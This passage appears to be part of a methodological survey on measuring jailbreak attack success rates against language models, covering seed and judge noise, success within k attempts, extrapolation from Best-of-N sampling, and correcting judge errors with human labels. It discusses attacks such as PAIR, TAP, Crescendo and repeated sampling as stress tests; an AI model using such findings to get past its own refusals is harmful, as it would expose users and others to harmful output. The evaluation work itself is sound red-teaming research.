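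Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of the chip company Qualcomm, take the shortcut in the appendix to their study of how chance affects attack success rates. They calculate Wilson intervals from 1,000 prompts and five random seeds as if they had 5,000 independent results. At an ASR of 50%, this gives a margin of plus or minus 1.4 points. If the success probabilities follow the Beta distribution above, r is 0.5 and the correct margin is about 2.4 points. If each prompt either always or never succeeds, the repeated runs add no information and the correct margin is 3.1 points, more than twice the calculated one. The error grows with the number of repetitions. With 100 behaviors and 50 responses each, there would also be 5,000 results, but the interval could be seven times too narrow.

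These figures apply to claims about harmful requests beyond those tested. For a claim about only the 1,000 tested prompts, Var(p) does not contribute to the uncertainty, and the pooled interval is, if anything, too wide.

### A new response is not a new attack run

An evaluator can repeat a test of a randomized attack by sending the same finished prompt to the model again, or by rerunning the whole attack with a new seed, which may produce a different prompt. Resending the prompt measures only the variation in the model's responses and the judge's verdicts. If one run of the attack happened to produce a prompt that fails on a behavior, a hundred more responses to that prompt will not show that another run would probably have succeeded.

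With R runs per behavior and K responses to the prompt from each run, the variance has three terms:

Var(ASR) = (1/n) [ V_behavior + V_run / R + V_response / (R K) ]

V_run is the variance between runs on the same behavior, and V_response is the variance between responses to the same attack prompt. Suppose that on every behavior, a run has a 25% chance of finding a prompt that succeeds 80% of the time, and otherwise finds one that never succeeds. The ASR is 20%, V_run is 0.12 and V_response is 0.04. On 100 behaviors, one run with one response each gives a standard error of 4.0 points. Sampling twenty responses per behavior from a single run lowers it only to 3.5 points, while twenty runs with one response each lower it to 0.9. Both use the same number of responses, but twenty runs require far more computation.

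With only one attack run per model, the measured difference between two models' attack success rates partly reflects which run was luckier. Replaying the stored prompts many times makes the difference look precise but doesn't remove that luck.

The formula also assumes that the attack searches separately on each behavior. Some attacks find a single suffix and append it to every request. A lucky suffix raises the success rate on all behaviors together, and testing more behaviors does not average this out. Wang makes the same point about the random seed used to train a model, which affects all of its answers. For a single-suffix attack, the evaluator needs several independent suffixes and should treat the results from each as a cluster.

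When the attack searches separately for each behavior, the results for individual behaviors give a much better estimate of run-to-run noise than the total scores do. Wang simulated 100 questions answered five times each, and the noise estimate from the five total scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the individual questions. The standard deviation across three or five seeds, which papers often report, is therefore a very rough estimate.

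### Seeds, judge temperature and repeated success

Monteuuis and colleagues tested four attacks. Best-of-N tries random variations of a request until one works, up to 10,000 in this study. PAIR uses a second language model to write and refine prompts, TAP adds a branching search to PAIR's method, and Crescendo leads the model toward the harmful request over several turns. The targets were Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, Google's Gemma 3 1B and IBM's Granite 4.0 1B. Two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, judged the responses. The researchers ran each attack with five seeds.

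The paper is inconsistent about how many prompts it used. The appendix gives 1,000, but the section on seeds attributes a large spread to "the small 10-prompt evaluation set". The main text describes the data as a subset of JailbreakBench, which has only 100 harmful behaviors, so the subset can't contain 1,000 different ones. Nearly all the reported rates and differences are even numbers of percentage points, as expected from ten prompts times five seeds. The seed results certainly come from ten prompts, and the other results probably do too.

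The study compared a rule that requires one harmful verdict with a rule that requires ten out of ten, keeping the target model's temperature, the judge's temperature and other settings at their defaults. (Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and at zero the model always chooses the most probable next word.) The stricter rule lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. For PAIR, the ASR fell from 96% to 80%. If the set had ten prompts, the Wilson interval for a rate of 80% is 67% to 89% when all 50 results are treated as independent, and 49% to 94% when only the ten prompts are counted.

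The two rules measure different quantities, so the gap between their results need not mean that a single evaluation overstates attack success, as Monteuuis and colleagues conclude. The average of single verdicts is an unbiased estimate of the average success probability p, while the stricter rule, which requires ten successes in a row, estimates the average of p¹⁰. If p were 0.8 on every behavior, the expected rates would be 80% and 11%, and both would be correct. The stricter rate matters little to an attacker who can try again.

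The judge's temperature had the largest effect. With the judge at temperature zero, requiring ten harmful verdicts gave the same ASR as requiring one, which suggests that the judge evaluated one stored response ten times rather than ten new responses. Raising the judge's temperature to 1.0 lowered the ten-verdict rate by 15 to 54 points, with the largest drop for Crescendo, from 86% to 32%. These drops therefore probably reflect noise in the judge. The introduction describes the 54 points as inflation of the single-verdict rate, which does not match these results. Moderate noise is enough to cause such a large drop, because a response that the judge calls harmful 90% of the time gets ten harmful verdicts in a row only 35% of the time.

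Changing the target model's temperature moved the ASR by at most 18 points, in no consistent direction. Rates from different seeds differed by up to 20 points in most combinations, and by 50 points for Best-of-N with the larger judge under the ten-verdict rule. With so few prompts, a 20-point spread could easily arise by chance. If an attack has an 80% chance of succeeding on each of ten prompts, the highest and lowest of five runs differ by about 28 points on average. With 100 prompts, they differ by about 9 points.

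PAIR ranked ahead of TAP, and TAP ahead of Best-of-N, throughout, which is some evidence that rankings of attacks are stable. The agreement between the one-verdict and ten-verdict rules is weak evidence because both apply to the same prompts. The agreement across seeds is better, though each seed reused the same few behaviors. Neither result shows that a ranking of models would hold. Switching to the larger judge lowered the ASR by up to 20 points for the 70-billion-parameter model and by less for smaller ones, and judge errors that differ between models can change their ranking.

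### How often refusals change

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured chance variation in responses to a much larger set of harmful requests, but without any attack. Larsen sent 876 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model responded to every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. A judge labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

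Between 18% and 28% of requests, depending on the model, received more than one label over the 20 responses. Part of this variation comes from having a middle label for partial compliance. With only two labels, the average across models falls from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as unsafe, and to 11.4% if it counts as safe. Between seeds at the same temperature, the label changed for an average of 7.8% of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0.

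These shares grow with the number of responses, so they can make chance look like a larger source of error than it is. A request with a 5% chance of compliance has a 64% chance of showing at least one change over 20 responses, even though the variance of each response, p(1 − p), is less than 0.05. Larsen also reports a better guide to the variance, which is how often responses agreed with the majority label for the same request. With partial compliance counted as unsafe, the average agreement was 96.8%. The average of p(1 − p) can then be at most about 0.03, while the total variance of a single outcome is about 0.14. Chance in the responses therefore accounts for at most about a quarter of the variance of a rate measured with one response per request, and collecting unlimited responses per request would shrink the standard error by at most about an eighth.

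For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority label of all 20 responses 92.5% of the time. Agreement with the majority of five seeds at the same temperature was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. Larsen concludes that single-response tests misclassify about 7.5% of requests and recommends at least three samples for 95% agreement. This is useful for deciding whether a particular request is safe, but the overall rate is off by less than 7.5 points because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

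The majority label is also a poor basis for an ASR. If a model had a 30% chance of complying with each request, then with enough repetitions the majority label would be "refusal" for every request, and the ASR would be 0%. Averaging the responses would give the correct 30%.

Response noise depends heavily on which behaviors a set contains. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses agreed, while none of the 15 self-harm requests were. A HarmBench result that includes the copyright behaviors will therefore have more response noise than one that excludes them. Attack prompts could be noisier still if they bring the model's chance of refusing close to 50%, but Larsen did not test any.

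### What temperature zero hides

Setting the temperature to zero removes response noise by replacing each success probability with 0 or 1, since the model always gives the same response. If the probabilities at normal temperature are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Var(p) is 1/12. In Miller's example, in which the answer is a single word, temperature zero rounds each probability to 0 or 1, which raises Var(p) to 1/4. The standard error of a one-response rate stays the same, but sampling more responses can no longer reduce it. Wang observed this shift on a test of code understanding, where question noise dominated at temperature 0.2 and response noise at 0.8, while the total was about the same.

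Lowering the temperature can also change the ASR itself. Suppose the first word of a response determines whether the model complies, and the model has a 30% chance of complying with each request. At temperature zero it always refuses, so the ASR is 0%, but users at normal temperature would get harmful answers to 30% of such requests. For this reason, Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variance, unless the goal is to study the model at that temperature. A developer who deploys a model at temperature zero has good reason to test it there. Anyone else who wants a repeatable result can save the sampled responses.

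Models can give different responses to the same request even at temperature zero. Larsen found that Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the same text on all five seeds for 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B for 17.6%. The variation probably came from tiny rounding differences in the hardware's calculations. The judge, which ran at its default temperature, sometimes labeled identical responses differently. This happened in 1 of 643 sets of five identical responses for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts to two commercial models ten times each at temperature zero. The responses matched exactly in 98.5% of comparisons for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

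### Error bars that count only reruns

Some evaluators rerun the same test several times and report the spread of the results as the uncertainty. This spread leaves out Var(p), so a deterministic test would have an error bar of zero width. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, advises readers to treat such intervals as lower bounds. OpenAI acknowledges in its GPT-5 documentation that resampling only the attempts on each problem can make intervals too narrow.

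Messing reanalyzed the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 computer tasks. The published intervals account only for variation between reruns, and they do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. When the intervals also account for the choice of tasks and the software that runs the models, they overlap for all 16 pairs, although two models can still differ significantly when their intervals overlap.

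An interval that accounts for the choice of behaviors can still be much too narrow, because prompt wording and the choice of judge also affect the result. Messing finds that the usual standard errors omit this variation and are therefore too small. According to Kaplan's summary, they are 40% to 60% too small, so the intervals should be roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide. Adding items makes the problem worse, because a judge's peculiarities affect every item and do not average out. In one simulation, the coverage of nominal 95% intervals fell from 42% to 7% as the number of items grew.

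In a safety example, Messing had three judges classify 141 items under five prompt wordings and three temperatures, with eight repetitions of each combination. Disagreement between judges about particular items accounted for 44% of the variance. Compared with one judge and one wording, using three of each cut the projected standard error by 49%. The full design cut it by only 3% more, at more than ten times the cost. The judges classified the same stored responses in every repetition, so the repetitions don't measure how much the tested model's responses vary. Kaplan measured variation from both the judge and the tested models when testing two small models for changes in behavior, and found that most of the noise came from the models.

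## Rates that count any success in many attempts

An attacker who gets a refusal can usually try again. Many studies allow for this by giving an attack k attempts on each behavior and counting a success if any of them works. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

rate within k attempts = average over behaviors of [ 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ ]

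With k = 1, this is the one-attempt rate, which depends only on the average of p across behaviors. For larger k, the rate depends on the whole distribution of p.

### Equal one-attempt rates, unequal risks

The three models in the table all have a one-attempt rate of 2%. The entries are rates in percent.

| Success probabilities | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
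| 0.02 on every behavior | 2 | 18 | 87 | 100 |
| Spread out, following Beta(0.2, 9.8) | 2 | 13 | 39 | 61 |
| 1 on 2% of behaviors, 0 elsewhere | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first and last rows are the extremes. For a given average p̄, the rate within k attempts is highest when the risk is the same on every behavior, which gives 1 − (1 − p̄)ᵏ. It is lowest, at p̄, when the attack always works on some behaviors and never on the rest. If a model's one-attempt rate is 2%, its rate within 100 attempts can therefore be anywhere from 2% to 87%.

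Rankings can also reverse as k grows. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a hypothetical example with three programming problems. One system solves them with probabilities of 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and another with 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. The first system has the higher one-attempt rate, 53% against 13%, but because it almost never solves the first problem, the second system overtakes it at 11 attempts (the paper gives roughly 20). In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured a similar reversal between two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The attack with the lower one-attempt rate on HarmBench had the higher rate within 15 attempts.

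### Estimating the rate from recorded attempts

The obvious method is to make exactly k attempts on each behavior and count the behaviors with a success. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, point out that this can have high variance. They make N attempts, with N at least k, and record the number of successes s. The estimate for one behavior is

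1 − C(N − s, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the N attempts. The fraction is the share of these groups of k that contain only failures. With 2 successes in 20 attempts and k = 5, 8,568 of the 15,504 possible groups contain no success, so the estimate is 44.7%. The average over behaviors estimates the rate within k attempts.

This estimator is unbiased because any k attempts chosen without looking at their outcomes are independent. They all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so each group of k attempts gives an unbiased estimate, and so does the average over all groups. Overlap between groups affects only the variance. The argument fails when k exceeds N, because there are no groups of that size.

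Chen and colleagues show that the simpler formula 1 − (1 − s/N)ᵏ is biased downward. If p is 0.01 and the evaluator makes 100 attempts, the true rate within 100 attempts is 63%, but the simpler formula gives 47% on average. Putting the overall ASR into the formula, instead of a separate s/N for each behavior, usually overestimates the rate because it assumes that the risk is the same on every behavior.

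*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists two conditions for the estimator: the attempts must be independent draws, and N should be reasonably large relative to k for a stable estimate. For attacks, the first condition means that each recorded attempt must redraw everything a real attacker would redraw. In the earlier example, each attack run had a 25% chance of finding a prompt that succeeds 80% of the time, and otherwise found one that never succeeds. Twenty responses to the prompt from a single run have a 25% chance of including a success, but if the twenty responses come from separate runs, the chance is 99%. An attack that learns from its failures also fails the first condition, because its tenth attempt differs from its first. An evaluator can still measure such an attack's success rate within k attempts by running it for k attempts on each behavior, but cannot regroup the attempts afterwards.

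### Intervals from whole behaviors

The simplest way to get a confidence interval is to calculate the estimate for each behavior and then bootstrap these estimates rather than individual verdicts. This keeps each behavior's attempts together, so the interval reflects both the choice of behaviors and chance in the attempts. To compare two models, the evaluator draws the same behaviors for both in each resample and recalculates the difference between their rates.

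When k equals N, each behavior's estimate is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 if none did. The Wilson interval and McNemar's test then apply as they do to a one-attempt rate, and they work better than the bootstrap near 0% or 100%, where the bootstrap fails. Recording more than k attempts makes the estimate more precise, but the gain is limited. For the middle model in the table, 100 behaviors with 100 attempts each give a standard error of 4.9 percentage points for the rate within 100 attempts. Unlimited attempts on the same number of behaviors would reduce it only to 4.0.

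### Stopping at the first success

To save money, many evaluators stop making attempts at a behavior once one succeeds. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* defines the ASR in a way that permits this. Stopping early doesn't change the rate within the full budget, because a behavior needs only one success to count. Evaluators can also still compute the rate within any smaller k, as the share of behaviors whose first success came by attempt k.

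However, the record no longer shows how often the attack succeeds, since s is always 0 or 1. The estimator above does not apply, because the number of attempts now depends on their outcomes. Treating the record as ordinary data can therefore cause large errors. If p is 0.02 on every behavior and the attack stops after a success or after 100 attempts, the share of successful attempts per behavior averages about 8%, four times the true value. The average is too high because a success on the first or second attempt is recorded as a rate of 100% or 50%. The only simple unbiased estimate of the one-attempt rate uses only the first attempt on each behavior.

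Early stopping also makes the data depend on one judge. If a second judge rejects the response that ended the search, there are no later attempts to score. If an attack stops for another reason, such as a time limit, the behavior is recorded as a failure after fewer than k attempts, which makes the rate too low.

### Predicting more attempts than anyone made

Testing a model 10,000 times on every behavior takes a lot of compute, so researchers try to predict the result from fewer attempts. Suppose an attack succeeds at least once in 100 attempts on 60 of 100 behaviors. If it can never succeed on the other 40, the rate will stay at 60% with more attempts. If each of them has a success probability of 0.001, the rate within 1,000 attempts will be about 85%. The recorded attempts barely distinguish these cases, since a behavior with a probability of 0.001 fails 100 times in a row about 90% of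 the time. Any prediction therefore depends on an assumption about the distribution of success probabilities below roughly 1/N, where N is the number of recorded attempts per behavior, because the data provide little information about that range.

Feng and colleagues assume that the success probabilities follow a Beta(α, β) distribution and estimate α and β from the number of successes on each behavior. For a large number of attempts k, the prediction from N recorded attempts is

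rate within k ≈ 1 − (1 − rate within N) × (N / k)^α

When α is smaller, more behaviors have success probabilities close to zero. In the example, the predicted rate within 1,000 attempts is 75% if α is 0.2 and 84% if it is 0.4. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts to predict rates within 1,000. Their mean absolute error was 1.66 points according to their abstract and 1.25 according to their introduction, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. Either error is small for a tenfold extrapolation. They also simulated 159 behaviors and found that 50 attempts on each were enough to estimate α and β well. But they drew the simulated probabilities from a Beta distribution, so this tests the fitting procedure and not the assumption that real probabilities follow that distribution.

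Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the assumption using far more data. In the main experiment, Biroli made 100 random variations of each of 400 AdvBench requests and sampled 300 responses to every variation, for 12 million responses from each of two Qwen models. A separate run used 10,000 variations per request with one response each. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of a request's average success probability approximately follows a bell curve. This distribution has fewer requests with probabilities extremely close to zero than a Beta distribution does, so the share of requests for which every attempt fails eventually shrinks faster as attempts increase.

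Biroli fitted the bell-curve model and the Beta distribution to the data with up to 100 variations, then used each to predict the share of requests that would resist up to 10,000. The bell-curve predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2 on both Qwen models, and the Beta predictions by about 1.7 on one and 2 on the other. That is evidence against the Beta distribution at very large numbers of attempts, though the practical difference can be small. On the smaller Qwen model, the two were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts and differed only where fewer than one request in 1,000 still resisted, which is less than one request in a set of 400. The bell-curve fit also used all 300 responses to each variation, or 30,000 per request, so an evaluator with 100 single attempts per behavior cannot expect the same accuracy.

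Biroli also shows that a finite set of requests gives little information about the success rate after very many attempts. Once the attack has succeeded on nearly every request, the share still unbroken depends on the single hardest one. For the smaller Qwen model, this happened after about 100 attempts. Resampling whole requests doesn't give a reliable interval at that point, because about 37% of the resamples leave out the hardest request.

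If a request has no recorded success, its success probability could be zero or merely small. Biroli therefore treats such requests as censored in the fit, meaning that the data give only an upper limit on the probability. An earlier version of the fit dropped the hardest requests, those with fewer than three successes. For Llama 3.1 8B, it used only 80 of 100 requests and gave a typical success probability of about 13%, compared with 6% when the fit includes all 100.

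These probabilities describe a judge's verdicts, which can be wrong. A blind human audit upheld only 14% of the main judge's positive verdicts on the smaller Qwen model, and more attempts give a judge more chances to record a false positive. The audit upheld 79% of the HarmBench classifier's positive verdicts. Biroli's predictions were about as accurate with that classifier as with the main judge, but the classifier found no success in 10,000 attempts for 5 of the 400 requests, while the main judge found at least one for every request.

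Biroli's fitted distributions suggest that the order of models can reverse in practice as attempts increase. If the logarithms follow bell curves with the fitted means and spreads, Llama 3.1 8B has a one-attempt rate of about 20% and Gemma 2 9B one of about 6%. Within 100 attempts, the order reverses, with about 86% for Llama and 96% for Gemma, because Llama's risk is much less evenly spread. These figures don't rank the two models fairly, since Biroli adjusted the strength of the random variations separately for each model to bring typical success rates to between 1% and 5%.

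### One attempt against 392

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat had ASRs of 89% and 31%. The first attack, by Huang and colleagues (2023), sampled eight responses to each unchanged request under each of 49 decoding settings, such as different temperatures. It counted as successful on a request if the best of the 392 responses succeeded. The second attack used a long search to find a prompt, then generated one response per request from the final prompt. The 89% is therefore close to the share of requests with at least one success in 392 attempts, while the 31% is a one-attempt rate.

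These rates estimate different quantities, and no significance test can correct for that. If each rate came from 100 behaviors, the gap would be more than eight standard errors, and a test would correctly show that the two true values differ. But they would differ even if a single attempt were equally likely to succeed with either attack. A request that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The same error would occur if an evaluator made 392 attempts per behavior on a cheap model and 10 on an expensive one. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success on every behavior, the expected rates would be 98% and 10%, even though the two models were equally robust.

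To measure the effect of the decoding settings themselves, Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of the 49 settings. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-attempt rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the rate within 49 attempts rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the success probability for many requests but raised it slightly above zero for others, and over many attempts the increases affect the rate much more than the decreases. For example, if the probabilities for two requests change from 0.5 and 0 to 0.4 and 0.1, their average is still 0.25, but the rate within 49 attempts rises from 50% to over 99%.

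The attack's benefit on this model therefore came mostly from making many attempts with varied responses. On the 7B version, the one-attempt rate rose more clearly with temperature, so the settings also helped on their own. Chen and colleagues had found a related pattern in code generation, where the best temperature for one of their models was 0.2 with one attempt and 0.8 with 100 attempts.

In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests, with no attack applied, to Llama 2 7B Chat at a temperature of 2.0. Within 50 attempts, 83% of the requests got at least one response that the judge counted as harmful. The best of 17 attacks in an earlier study of the same requests had reached 88% in roughly 50 attempts, and most of the others were below 60%. The comparison is approximate because the two studies used different judges, and many of the 160 requests were not clearly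 harmful. The 95% Wilson interval for the 83% runs from about 76% to 88%. Still, a study that reports an attack's success rate within 50 attempts should show that the attack does better than repeating the plain request 50 times.

### Matching the number and arrangement of attempts

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, changing the number of attempts allowed reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna 7B in a test on 50 AdvBench requests. In the first setup, an attack that rewrites each request got five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while a fixed-template attack got one response. Success rates were 64% for the rewriting attack and 32% for the template attack. In the second setup, the rewriting attack got one search of up to five rounds and the template attack got five responses. The rates were then 16% and 66%.

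The two gaps run in opposite directions, and the choice of requests would not easily explain gaps this large. Even assuming the least favorable overlap between the attacks' successes, exact paired tests give p-values of about 0.03 and below 0.001. These tests don't account for variation between attack runs, and the study ran each setup only once and claims no statistical significance. The more important problem is that each setup measures a different pair of quantities.

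The experiment also changed both the number and the arrangement of attempts, so it cannot show which mattered more, though the formula for repeated attempts gives some indication. If one search has a 0.16 probability of success on every request, five independent searches reach 58%, close to the observed 64%. If one response to the template has a 0.32 probability of success on every request, five independent responses reach 85%. The observed 66% lies between that upper limit and the lower limit of 32%, as expected if some requests are harder than others.

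The study's test of unchanged requests shows how little a one-attempt result can reveal about success over repeated attempts. The 50% rate mentioned earlier came from 100 responses per request by Llama 2 7B at a temperature of 0.8. With one response per request, the same Qwen3-based judge found no successes. If every response had a 0.7% chance of success, about 50% of requests would succeed at least once in 100 attempts, but a test with one response to each of 50 requests would find no successes about 70% of the time.

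A fair comparison of two models therefore gives both the same number of attempts, with the same arrangement and stopping rule. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* adds that equal numbers of responses do not guarantee equal computation, since some attacks also call other models or run long searches. Unequal computation matters more when comparing attacks than when comparing models under the same attack.

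The evaluator should choose k, the number of attempts, before seeing the results, because the size of a gap depends heavily on it. If one model has a 1% chance of success per attempt on every behavior and another has 2%, the gap is 1 point with one attempt, 24 points within 50 attempts and less than 1 point within 500, when both rates are close to 100%. An evaluator who chose k afterwards could present the same two models as nearly equal or as very different.

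When two models' curves cross, which model is more robust depends on the number of attempts. Success rates for one or two attempts matter most if users are expected to ask only once or twice, while rates for more attempts, up to the number recorded, matter more for automated attacks. If the published file of verdicts also lists the number of attempts and successes for every behavior, readers can calculate the rate, the gap and its interval for any k up to N, provided the attempts were independent and did not stop at the first success.

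## Judge errors that differ between models

The intervals and tests so far treat the judge's verdicts as correct. If the judge makes more mistakes on one model than on another, the measured gap between the models is wrong, and testing more behaviors won't correct it.

### How judge errors change the measured rate

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the probability that the judge reports a success when the response really meets the study's success criterion. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the probability that it reports a success when the response does not. If the true attack success rate is α, a share α of the responses are real successes and the rest are failures, so

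expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

If a judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, true attack success rates of 1% and 3% become measured rates of 5.9% and 7.6%, which shrinks a threefold difference to a factor of about 1.3. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measured rate is too high when the true rate is below FPR/(FPR + 1 − TPR), which is 33% here, and too low above that point. False positives are therefore the main problem for well-defended models, whose true rates are low.

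If the judge has the same error rates on two models, subtracting one expected rate from the other gives

measured gap = (TPR − FPR) × true gap

In this example, a true gap of 10 points appears as 8.5. The order of the models is still correct, but detecting the gap takes roughly 40% more behaviors, and an equivalence test becomes too easy to pass.

If a judge's error rates differ between models, two equally robust models can have different measured attack success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models whose true rates are both 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The judge's TPR is 76% and its FPR 16% on model A, so the expected measured rate is 46%. On model B, the TPR is 90% and the FPR 30%, so the expected measured rate is 60%. A larger sample makes this false difference more statistically significant, since a 14-point gap has a p-value of about 0.005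 with 200 behaviors per model and about 0.0001 with 400.

When true attack success rates are low, a difference in the judge's FPR between two models shifts the gap between their measured rates by almost the same amount. Suppose both models have a true rate of 2% and the judge's TPR is 90% for both, but its FPR is 1% for one model and 6% for the other. The measured rates are then 2.8% and 7.7%.

### Evidence that errors depend on the model

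Models refuse in different styles, and a judge may misread some of those styles. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both frequently mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models. They also cite evidence that language models favor their own outputs when judging.

Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on 5,269,564 responses. They ran ten attacks on 25 models, using the 300 HarmBench behaviors that don't involve copyright, although some runs did not finish. The judges were HarmBench's classifier, built on Llama 2 13B, and StrongREJECT's, built on Gemma 2B, whose scores above 0.5 counted as successes. StrongREJECT's judge gave lower attack success rates, as its stricter definition would suggest, but the size of the discrepancy depended on the model and the attack. It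 reached 24% for some models and 25% for some attacks, and it varied even among four models derived from Mistral 7B.

Without human labels, this comparison cannot show which judge was wrong. Some of the discrepancy may not be error, because a model that often complies in vague terms can meet HarmBench's criterion but not StrongREJECT's. Beyer and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if any one of many attempts succeeded, which can magnify disagreement. Still, their result shows that the choice of judge can change the size of a gap between two models, and sometimes its direction.

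In *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026), eight language models graded responses from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B to the same 900 attack prompts. All eight graders' scores showed more compliance from Qwen, but the gap ranged from 0.8 to 6.6 points. Human annotators labeled about 90 to 100 responses from each model, and their labels gave the opposite order, with estimated compliance of 27.1% for Qwen and 28.2% for Gemma. After weighting, the effective sample sizes for the human labels were only 59 and 33, so the human-labeled gap has a standard error of about 10 points, which is too large to determine which model is more robust.

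Bin Safi's results also show why overall agreement is a poor measure of a judge. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the reference judge on 78.0% of the Gemma responses without labeling any as compliance, because most of the responses were refusals. Counting how often a judge uses each label reveals this failure without any human labels.

### The error rates behind a leaderboard

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organization FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measured their judge's errors on four models. The judge counted a response as a success only if three automated evaluators agreed. The team hand-labeled 400 responses from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and 200 from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The judge's overall FPR was 2.3%, and it missed 23.6% of real successes. These rates correspond to 8 false positives among 354 failures and 58 misses among 246 successes, which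 gives 95% Wilson intervals of 1.1% to 4.4% and 18.7% to 29.3%.

The judge's false positive rate was 4.6% for Gemini and below 3.0% for the other models. Its miss rate was 24.7% for Gemini and 23.0% for Grok. Timm and colleagues conclude that judge errors do not affect comparisons between models, but these data are too few to show that the errors are equal. Even if the 246 successes were split evenly between Gemini and Grok, the difference in miss rates would have a standard error of 5.4 points and a confidence interval from about −9 to 12 points. The sample also leaves out Grok 4.5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, three of the four models in the headline results.

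The sampling method can also make the evaluators' miss rate look too low. For Grok and Gemini, the team drew equal numbers of responses that the evaluators had accepted and rejected. Suppose evaluators accept 100 of 1,000 responses, and humans check all 100 accepted responses and 100 of the rejected ones, finding 95 and 10 real successes respectively. The miss rate in the sample is 10/105, or about 10%, but in the full set the evaluators missed about 90 of 185 successes, or 49%. The published totals appear to be simple counts that don't correct for this.

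The main contrast in the leaderboard is too large for false positives alone to explain, but misses could contribute to it. A jailbreak counts as universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the 72 requests in some domain. Random search found 63 such jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for the other two models. An FPR of a few percent cannot produce 54 successes out of 72. But with a miss rate of 23.6% and independent errors, even a jailbreak that worked on every request would fall below the threshold about a third of the time. If the evaluator missed far more successes on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol than on the other models, that would help produce zeros. Ruling this out would require human labels on those two models' responses.

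### Correcting the rate with human labels

If the error rates are known, the equation for the measured rate can be solved for the true one:

corrected rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, it gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60, both 50%.

The evaluator has to estimate the judge's error rates from a calibration sample, a set of responses that both humans and the judge have labeled. Suppose an attack on 600 behaviors produces one response for each, and humans label a random 200 of them. They find 50 successes, of which the judge labeled 45 as successes (TPR 90%), and 150 failures, of which it labeled 15 as successes (FPR 10%). The judge labels 120 of the other 400 responses as successes, or 30%. The corrected rate is (0.30 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10),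 or 25%.

Lee and colleagues give a standard error that includes the uncertainty of the calibration sample:

SE² = [ p̂(1 − p̂)/n + (1 − a)² FPR(1 − FPR)/h₀ + a² TPR(1 − TPR)/h₁ ] / (TPR − FPR)²

p̂ is the measured rate on n responses, a is the corrected rate, and h₀ and h₁ are the numbers of human-labeled failures and successes. In the example, the three terms are 0.000525, 0.000338 and 0.000113. Their sum divided by 0.64 is 0.00152, so the standard error is 3.9 points and the 95% interval runs from 17.3% to 32.7%. Treating the error rates as exactly known would give a standard error of 2.9 points. Lee and colleagues also add a few artificial successes and failures to each count to improve coverage on small samples, which changes the interval to 17.3% to 33.2%.

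The method is fragile because it divides by TPR − FPR. Halving this difference from 0.8 to 0.4 doubles the standard error if the other terms stay the same, and no correction is possible when the difference is zero. For a well-defended model, the measured rate can fall below the estimated FPR, which makes the corrected rate negative, and the evaluator then has to replace it with zero.

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, using 1,000 test responses and 200 labeled ones. Their corrected interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time at each of the 21 true rates they tried. The uncorrected interval almost never contained it, except at a few rates where false positives and false negatives roughly cancel.

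### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same labels to estimate the judge's average error, then subtracts that error from the judge's rate on the unlabeled responses. In the example, the judge marks 60 of the 200 labeled responses as successes, 10 more than the humans do, so its rate is 5 percentage points too high. The estimate is 30% − 5%, or 25%.

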